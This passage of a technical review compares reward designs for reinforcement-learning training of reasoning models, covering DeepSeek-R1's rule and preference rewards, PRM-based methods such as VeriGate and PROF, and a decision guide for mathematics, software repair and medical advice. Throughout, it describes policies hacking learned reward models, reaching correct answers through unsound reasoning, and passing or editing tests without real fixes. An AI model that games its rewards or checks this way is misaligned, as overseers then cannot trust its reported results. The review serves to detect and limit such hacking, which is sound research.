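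This version of GRPO needs a new group of samples at every turn, which is manageable for two turns, but a four-turn task with groups of eight would need 512 attempts per question. Wei and colleagues therefore used PPO for longer searches, with an AI judge scoring each turn. The resulting agent averaged 44.7% accuracy on seven sets of questions, compared with 43.2% for an agent trained on answer rewards alone. Some of that small gain may come from formatting, because the judged agent followed the required format 99.9% of the time and the other agent 89.5%.

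None of the policies trained in these comparisons is a leading model. The largest is the 30-billion-parameter coding agent, which uses only 3 billion parameters per token.

### Accuracy is the wrong measure of misspecification

Nearly all of these studies count correct answers or passed tests. Suppose two policies each solve 80 of 100 problems like Ana's. The first writes 75 solutions like A and 5 like B, and the second writes 50 like A and 30 like B. Both are 80% accurate, but trace error is 6% for the first and 38% for the second. If a new reward turned the second policy into the first, an accuracy test would show no improvement.

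Researchers who examine only wrong answers miss faulty reasoning that leads to correct ones. Yin and colleagues found that training reduced reasoning errors on MATH from 26.6% to about 20%, but they counted every correctly answered problem as free of such errors.

Mang and colleagues compared training on an exact check of the final answer with training on rubric-based marks, and examined the reasoning behind correct answers. Of the AIME problems that each policy solved at least once, 46% had at least one sound solution after training on final answers, compared with 75% after training on the marks. This is direct evidence that a different reward reduced unsound reasoning behind correct answers, although it comes from one small model and an AI judge assessed the reasoning.

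No published study appears to compare an exact check, an ORM, a PRM and an AI judge on the same problems under one update rule, with people grading the reasoning behind correct answers. Uesato and colleagues came closest in 2022, but they did not test an AI judge, and their human raters often disagreed about which solutions were flawed.

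## How are the methods combined, and how should one choose?

Without such a comparison, developers have to choose on partial evidence. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek's choices in detail. The company chose what to score and who would judge according to the kind of prompt, and it used GRPO throughout.

### DeepSeek-R1: rules first, preferences last

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, on reasoning problems using only rule-based rewards. One rule rewarded a correct answer, and another, with equal weight, rewarded a fixed format that separates the reasoning from the answer. GRPO compared 16 answers to each question. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

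Neither rule scored the content of the reasoning, so B would have received the same reward as A. DeepSeek left the reasoning unconstrained because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The resulting reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1 itself, the team added a reward equal to the share of words in the right language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about level, but slightly lowered coding scores, which the team accepted to make the output easier to read.

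DeepSeek used no learned outcome or process reward model for reasoning. It had found that policies hack such models in large-scale training, and retraining them takes compute and complicates the system. It relied on rules instead, which narrowed what the model could practise. The team left proofs out of its 26,000 mathematics questions because proofs are hard to verify.

Rules can't score creative writing or general advice, so for these prompts DeepSeek turned to AI feedback:

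1. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, compared two answers to each prompt four times, with the order chosen at random each time.
2. The team averaged the four verdicts and kept only pairs with a clear difference.
3. It balanced the data so that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall.
4. It trained a helpfulness reward model on the resulting 66,000 pairs.

Steps 1 and 3 target position and length bias. When each pair is shown four times in random order, one pair in eight will, on average, have the same order all four times, so showing each order twice would have cancelled position bias more reliably. Neither step removes self-preference. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. A separate safety model, trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, scored both the reasoning and the summary.

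The second stage of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps, and the preference rewards were used only in the last 400. DeepSeek had seen the risk of using them for longer in one training run, where the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. That was one run with one reward model, so it doesn't establish a safe limit for other cases. But the team had few other safeguards. It replaced the reference copy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the KL penalty limited drift within each stretch of training but not the total drift.

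| Test | Before the second stage | After it |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (conversation) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (conversation) | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating | 1746 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 45.6 | 49.2 |

Conversation improved greatly and reasoning did not suffer. The improvement can't all be attributed to the preference rewards, because the stage also continued the rule-based training. The Arena-Hard gain is also suspect because DeepSeek-V3 had judged the training pairs with Arena-Hard's own prompt format, so the policy was in effect being trained for the benchmark. Human votes are better evidence. A week after its release, R1 shared first place in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, where users compare anonymous models.

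The choice of update rule mattered least. In a comparison on MATH, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting, but nearly as well after the team tuned one parameter. GRPO did not need this tuning.

Other developers have divided their prompts in a similar way. For the medical model in *Baichuan-M1* (2025), the developers used rules where a textbook or case history supplied the diagnosis and a preference model where the answer was uncertain. They built expert opinion into the preference data to reduce reward hacking.

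### Four ways to add step-level information

R1's reasoning training has two problems. It rewards B, and the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails. Four later designs each use information about steps to address one of these problems, and each limits the damage a bad step score can do.

| Design | Role of the step information | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|
| VeriGate | A PRM scores steps only when every answer in the group failed | None |
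| PROF | A PRM decides which answers to train on | Usually drops it |
| Verifiable Process Reward Models | A program checks each step against written rules | Depends on the rules |
| Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization | An AI judge finds the first error in failed answers | None |

### VeriGate: the PRM as a fallback

Groups in which every answer fails are common on hard problems. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model earned no reward on 45.6% of its MATH prompts and 82.9% of those from a harder dataset. One pass of GRPO training lowered these rates only to 39.9% and 78.2%.

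VeriGate leaves GRPO alone whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers. If every answer is wrong, it takes the PRM's score r for each step and adds the scores of all later steps in the same answer. It then normalises these sums over the whole group:

$$c_{i,j}=\sum_{k\ge j} r_{i,k},\qquad A_{i,j}=\frac{c_{i,j}-\bar c}{\sigma(c)}$$

Here i indexes the answer and j the step. Suppose a group consists of answers C and D, and the PRM gives 1 to C's multiplication and 0 to the other three steps. The multiplication then gets an advantage of +1.73, and every other step gets −0.58.

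Averages over the six mathematics tests show how much depends on the gate:

| Reward for the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer check only | 24.8% |
| PRM only, one score per answer | 10.0% |
| The same PRM score, but only for failed groups | 26.7% |
| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Adding the gate fixed even the crude version that gives each answer a single PRM score. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 42.0% to 43.6%. The paper's headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative improvements, so a jump from a low starting score inflates them. More than two-thirds of the smaller model's gain comes from one test, and Dr. GRPO reached 26.6% without a PRM.

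Agrawal and colleagues prove that the policy gains nothing from adding the same amount to all the sums c in a group, or from multiplying them all by the same positive number. The proof does not cover padding. If C opens with two empty steps that the PRM passes, the advantages in the example become +1.73 and +0.87 for the empty steps, 0 for the multiplication and −0.87 for the rest. The method therefore depends on the gate to keep such groups from dominating training.

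The team also scored the trained policies with Math-Shepherd's PRM, which was not used in this training. VeriGate's solutions averaged 0.14, compared with 0.03 for a policy trained on the training PRM alone. This suggests that VeriGate did not merely learn one PRM's quirks. But the scores are weak evidence of sound reasoning, because each policy solved fewer than 2% of the problems in that test.

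### PROF: the PRM as a filter

VeriGate can't help with B, because B's answer is right and the answer check stays in charge. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, address that case with PROF, short for Process Consistency Filter. The policy writes more answers than the update needs, and a PRM helps decide which ones to keep:

1. A program marks each answer right or wrong.
2. The PRM scores the steps, and the method averages them for each answer.
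3. Right answers compete only with right answers, and those with the highest averages stay. In one version, wrong answers stay at random. In the other, the method prefers wrong answers with poor steps.
4. The method keeps right and wrong answers in numbers as equal as possible.
5. GRPO trains on the remaining answers, with only the program's verdict as the reward.

Suppose we filter the four pen solutions down to two, using the invented step scores from earlier. Among the right answers, A averages 0.97 and B 0.15, so A stays. Among the wrong answers, D averages 0.23 and C 0.51, so the version that filters both groups keeps D. GRPO then reinforces A and discourages D. It ignores B and no longer penalises C's correct multiplication.

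The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests. In the "blended" runs, the team added the PRM's average score to the reward.

| Base model | Answer check only | Blended | PROF, right answers filtered | PROF, both filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

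Blending always did worse than ignoring the PRM, and the policy learned to write long, repetitive steps. Filtering the right answers helped all three models, but filtering the wrong ones as well hurt the Llama model. Ye and colleagues recommend filtering only the right ones when the PRM is less reliable or the policy's answers differ from those the PRM was trained on.

Blending can work with other settings. In *Step-GRPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues weight format, correctness and PRM score 1:4:3, so a wrong answer with perfect steps can't outscore a right one in the same format. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 28.7% to 36.7% on AIME 2024, a gain of two or three problems out of 30.

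PROF's effect on reasoning is smaller than its design suggests. Claude found flaws in the reasoning behind 26.3% of the right answers that the 7-billion-parameter model gave before training. Dropping the half with the lowest step scores removed 65.9% of the flawed answers, while dropping half at random would have removed 50%. About 18% of the remaining answers were flawed. On the test problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found flaws in 6% of the PROF-trained model's right answers, compared with 8% for ordinary GRPO. An auditor would need about 1,300 solutions from each policy for a gap that small to reach two standard errors.

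The filter also leaves some incentive to score well with the PRM. The policy learns from right answers with high step scores, so a style that the PRM overrates can still spread, though only among right answers. Ye and colleagues guard against the obvious cases by penalizing solutions with only one step or too many. If every right answer in a group uses B's method, the filter keeps the version with the highest step scores.

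### Written rules for each step

Both designs still rely on a learned scorer. In *Beyond Outcome Verification*, Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026) replace it with rules that a program applies to the reasoning steps. These Verifiable Process Reward Models suit structured reasoning, where a guideline sets the steps in advance.

Rating the risk of bias in a medical trial is an example of such reasoning. *MetaRigor* (2026), an automated system for reviewing medical evidence, uses a standard tool that divides the judgment into five parts: how the trial assigned patients, whether they received the intended treatment, missing data, how the researchers measured the outcome, and which results they chose to report. The overall rating must be high if any part has a high risk, and low if all five have a low risk.

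Suppose a trial's only serious fault is missing data, but a model overlooks this and wrongly criticises how the trial assigned patients. Its overall rating of "high" is still correct, so an outcome check gives it full reward. This is B's error in a medical setting. A program that compares all five ratings with stored expert ratings finds both mistakes. Even without stored ratings, a program can catch a model that rates one part "high" and the whole trial "low", which contradicts the guideline.

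Pronesti and colleagues report better use of evidence and more coherent logic. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) describes a related method that first fine-tunes the model to write in a predictable structure. A program then extracts individual claims and compares them with known facts, and the reward's weights on different types of claim change as the model's abilities change. In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026), Yuan, Xu and colleagues score each move an agent makes in games such as Minesweeper, and conclude that step checks are most useful when they are frequent and accurate.

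A rule catches only the errors it was written to catch, so a program that checks only the arithmetic would pass B. To reject B, the rule has to require the total cost of the pens, and somebody has to write such a rule for every type of problem. The rule may also reject a sound method that its writer didn't anticipate.

### AI feedback when every answer failed

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization*, return to failed groups but use a general language model in place of a PRM. The judge reads a failed answer alongside a reference solution and looks for the first mistake. The share of the answer before that mistake, s, becomes a partial reward:

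$$r=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(s-\gamma)}}$$

If β is 10 and γ is 0.5, a five-step answer earns 0.73 if it goes wrong after the third step and 0.05 if it goes wrong after the first. To reduce errors, the team takes the majority verdict from several judgments of where the mistake is.

A small model of the training explains the expected benefit. Suppose a solution has two steps, the policy gets the first right with probability p and, after a correct first step, the second with probability q. With groups of two answers, the average push towards each correct step is

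| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | ½ p(1 − p)q | ½ pq(1 − q) |
| With partial credit | ½ p(1 − p) | ½ p²q(1 − q) |

If p is 0.5 and q is 0.1, partial credit strengthens the push towards the right first step tenfold but halves the push towards the right second step. Chen and colleagues prove that if p and q both start at 0.5 and the judge makes no mistakes, partial credit stays ahead overall at every later update.

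In real training, average accuracy on nine mathematics tests was 0.7 to 2.5 points higher than with GRPO alone, across five models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, though scores on some individual tests fell. The largest gain came with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, ahead of OpenAI's o4-mini. The team used the judge only in the first three of 12 passes through the data, which kept the extra time to about 2.5%.

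Because the judge has a reference, it doesn't need to be able to solve the problem itself. The reference can be just the final answer, although the team's experiments used worked solutions. The reward is also a single number per answer. In a failed group of C and D, C has the better start, so GRPO reinforces all of C, including the step "20 − 12 = 7", which VeriGate penalises.

### Five questions, in order

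These results suggest an order in which to make the decisions. Each answer narrows the options for the next.

1. *Can a program check the result?* If so, start with the program and add a learned scorer only for what it leaves out. If it can check only some prompts, separate them from the rest, as DeepSeek did.
2. *Does the check cover what matters?* Have someone who knows the subject read a sample of answers that pass. If B would be acceptable to the users, an outcome check is enough. If not, extend the rule or add another score.
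3. *Can people define the steps and judge them?* Where a guideline settles both, write rules for the steps. Where only a learned PRM is available, use it as a filter or a fallback before trying it as a reward. Where experts disagree about what a good step is, score whole answers.
4. *How well does the judge agree with experts?* Test it on the policy's own answers, and on empty and irrelevant ones. If it does badly, fix it or use it only briefly.
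5. *Which held-out measure would reveal hacking?* Choose one that the reward doesn't use and that doesn't share its blind spots. Stop when it falls while the reward rises.

The fourth question deserves effort because *PRIME* (Wang, 2026) found that a verifier's accuracy on a benchmark of mathematics and engineering problems closely predicted how much training with that verifier helped (R² above 0.92). Plesner and colleagues found a much looser link for judges that apply rubrics, so a team should also try a short training run before committing to a judge.

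The choice between GRPO and PPO can wait until the end, because it mainly affects cost and stability.

### Competition mathematics

A program can compare final answers, so rule-based rewards with GRPO are the natural starting point. If users need only the answer, the developer can stop there and test the model on held-out problems written after its training data ends.

If the derivation matters, checking only the final answer is not enough, and the third question becomes important. Mathematicians can usually say which step is wrong, and good PRMs exist, so PROF is a reasonable first addition. Stronger process checks may help more. Wang reports that training with process-aware verifiers beat training with outcome-only checks by 7 to 9 points on three sets of competition problems.

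A team should check how many groups fail completely before adding a method to handle them. At a success rate of 5%, 44% of groups of 16 fail completely, but only 4% of groups of 64 do, so larger groups or easier problems may be a simpler remedy. VeriGate and AI feedback make more sense when the policy almost never succeeds and its failures still contain useful steps.

Proofs have no final number to compare, but a program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. For proofs in ordinary prose, the developer needs a judge and has to start again at the fourth question.

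The held-out measure should be the share of correct answers reached by flawed reasoning, as judged by mathematicians who read solutions from before and after training. Accuracy won't work here because it counts B as a success. If the flawed share falls from 30% to 15%, about 60 correct-answer solutions from each policy are enough to detect the drop.

### Repairing software

Tests can check a bug fix. DeepSeek's training data for R1 included 8,000 bugs from real projects, each with tests that the faulty code failed. But code may pass the tests and still have the bug, so most of the effort should go into making the tests reliable. The agent must not be able to edit them, and incorrect fixes must fail them.

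DeepSeek's method of building tests for programming-contest problems is a useful example for teams that repair software. A language model wrote programs that generate test inputs. The team discarded any test that known correct solutions failed, then selected tests that exposed known wrong ones. Software-repair teams could do the same, using accepted patches as the correct solutions and rejected patches as the wrong ones.

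Steps are hard to define in this work. An agent may read ten files before making one edit, and nobody can say whether opening the fourth was correct. Scoring whole attempts is therefore safer, and Shum and colleagues got good results by adding an ORM's score to the test result. A team that wants to reward the reasoning can require success first. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Posterior GRPO, which adds a reward for reasoning quality only when the final program is correct, so the policy can't earn that reward by explaining a broken repair well.

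An ORM or judge should agree with the project's maintainers about which patches are acceptable, including on patches that pass the tests for the wrong reason. For the held-out measure, the team can reserve a stricter set of tests and ask maintainers whether they would accept a sample of the patches. Evaluation time may limit all this. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because the evaluations took so long.

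### Medical advice

A program can check only a small part of medical advice. It can compare a diagnosis with a case history, as in Baichuan-M1, but it can't check whether the answer explained the uncertainty, asked about other medicines or referred an urgent case to hospital. The developer should keep the rule-based check for the diagnosis and use a judge for the rest.

*FaithMed* (2026) divides evidence-based reasoning into five recognised steps: asking a question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it and assessing the result. An AI judge marks each step against the rubrics that apply to it. The method then compares each step only with others that the model took in a similar situation with similar evidence. This gives finer credit than one mark for the whole answer. The judge still decides what counts as a good appraisal, so dividing the reasoning into steps does not guarantee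 correct marks.

The choice therefore depends mainly on how reliable the judge is. Doctors should mark a sample of the policy's own answers without seeing the judge's marks, and the team should look most closely at answers the judge wrongly passes. The rubric should also penalize false, irrelevant and dangerous statements substantially, because in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, medical answers became longer and less accurate even with a strong judge.

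Doctors should provide the held-out measure by comparing whole answers, without the rubric, at several points during training. A benchmark with similar rubrics is not enough because it can miss the same faults, as HealthBench did in that study.

If the judge and the doctors often disagree, the team should not optimise against the judge for long. For tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek fine-tuned on human-annotated data and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. In medical advice, where a persuasive error can injure someone, a team with a poor judge would do better to skip reinforcement learning and fine-tune on answers written or corrected by doctors.
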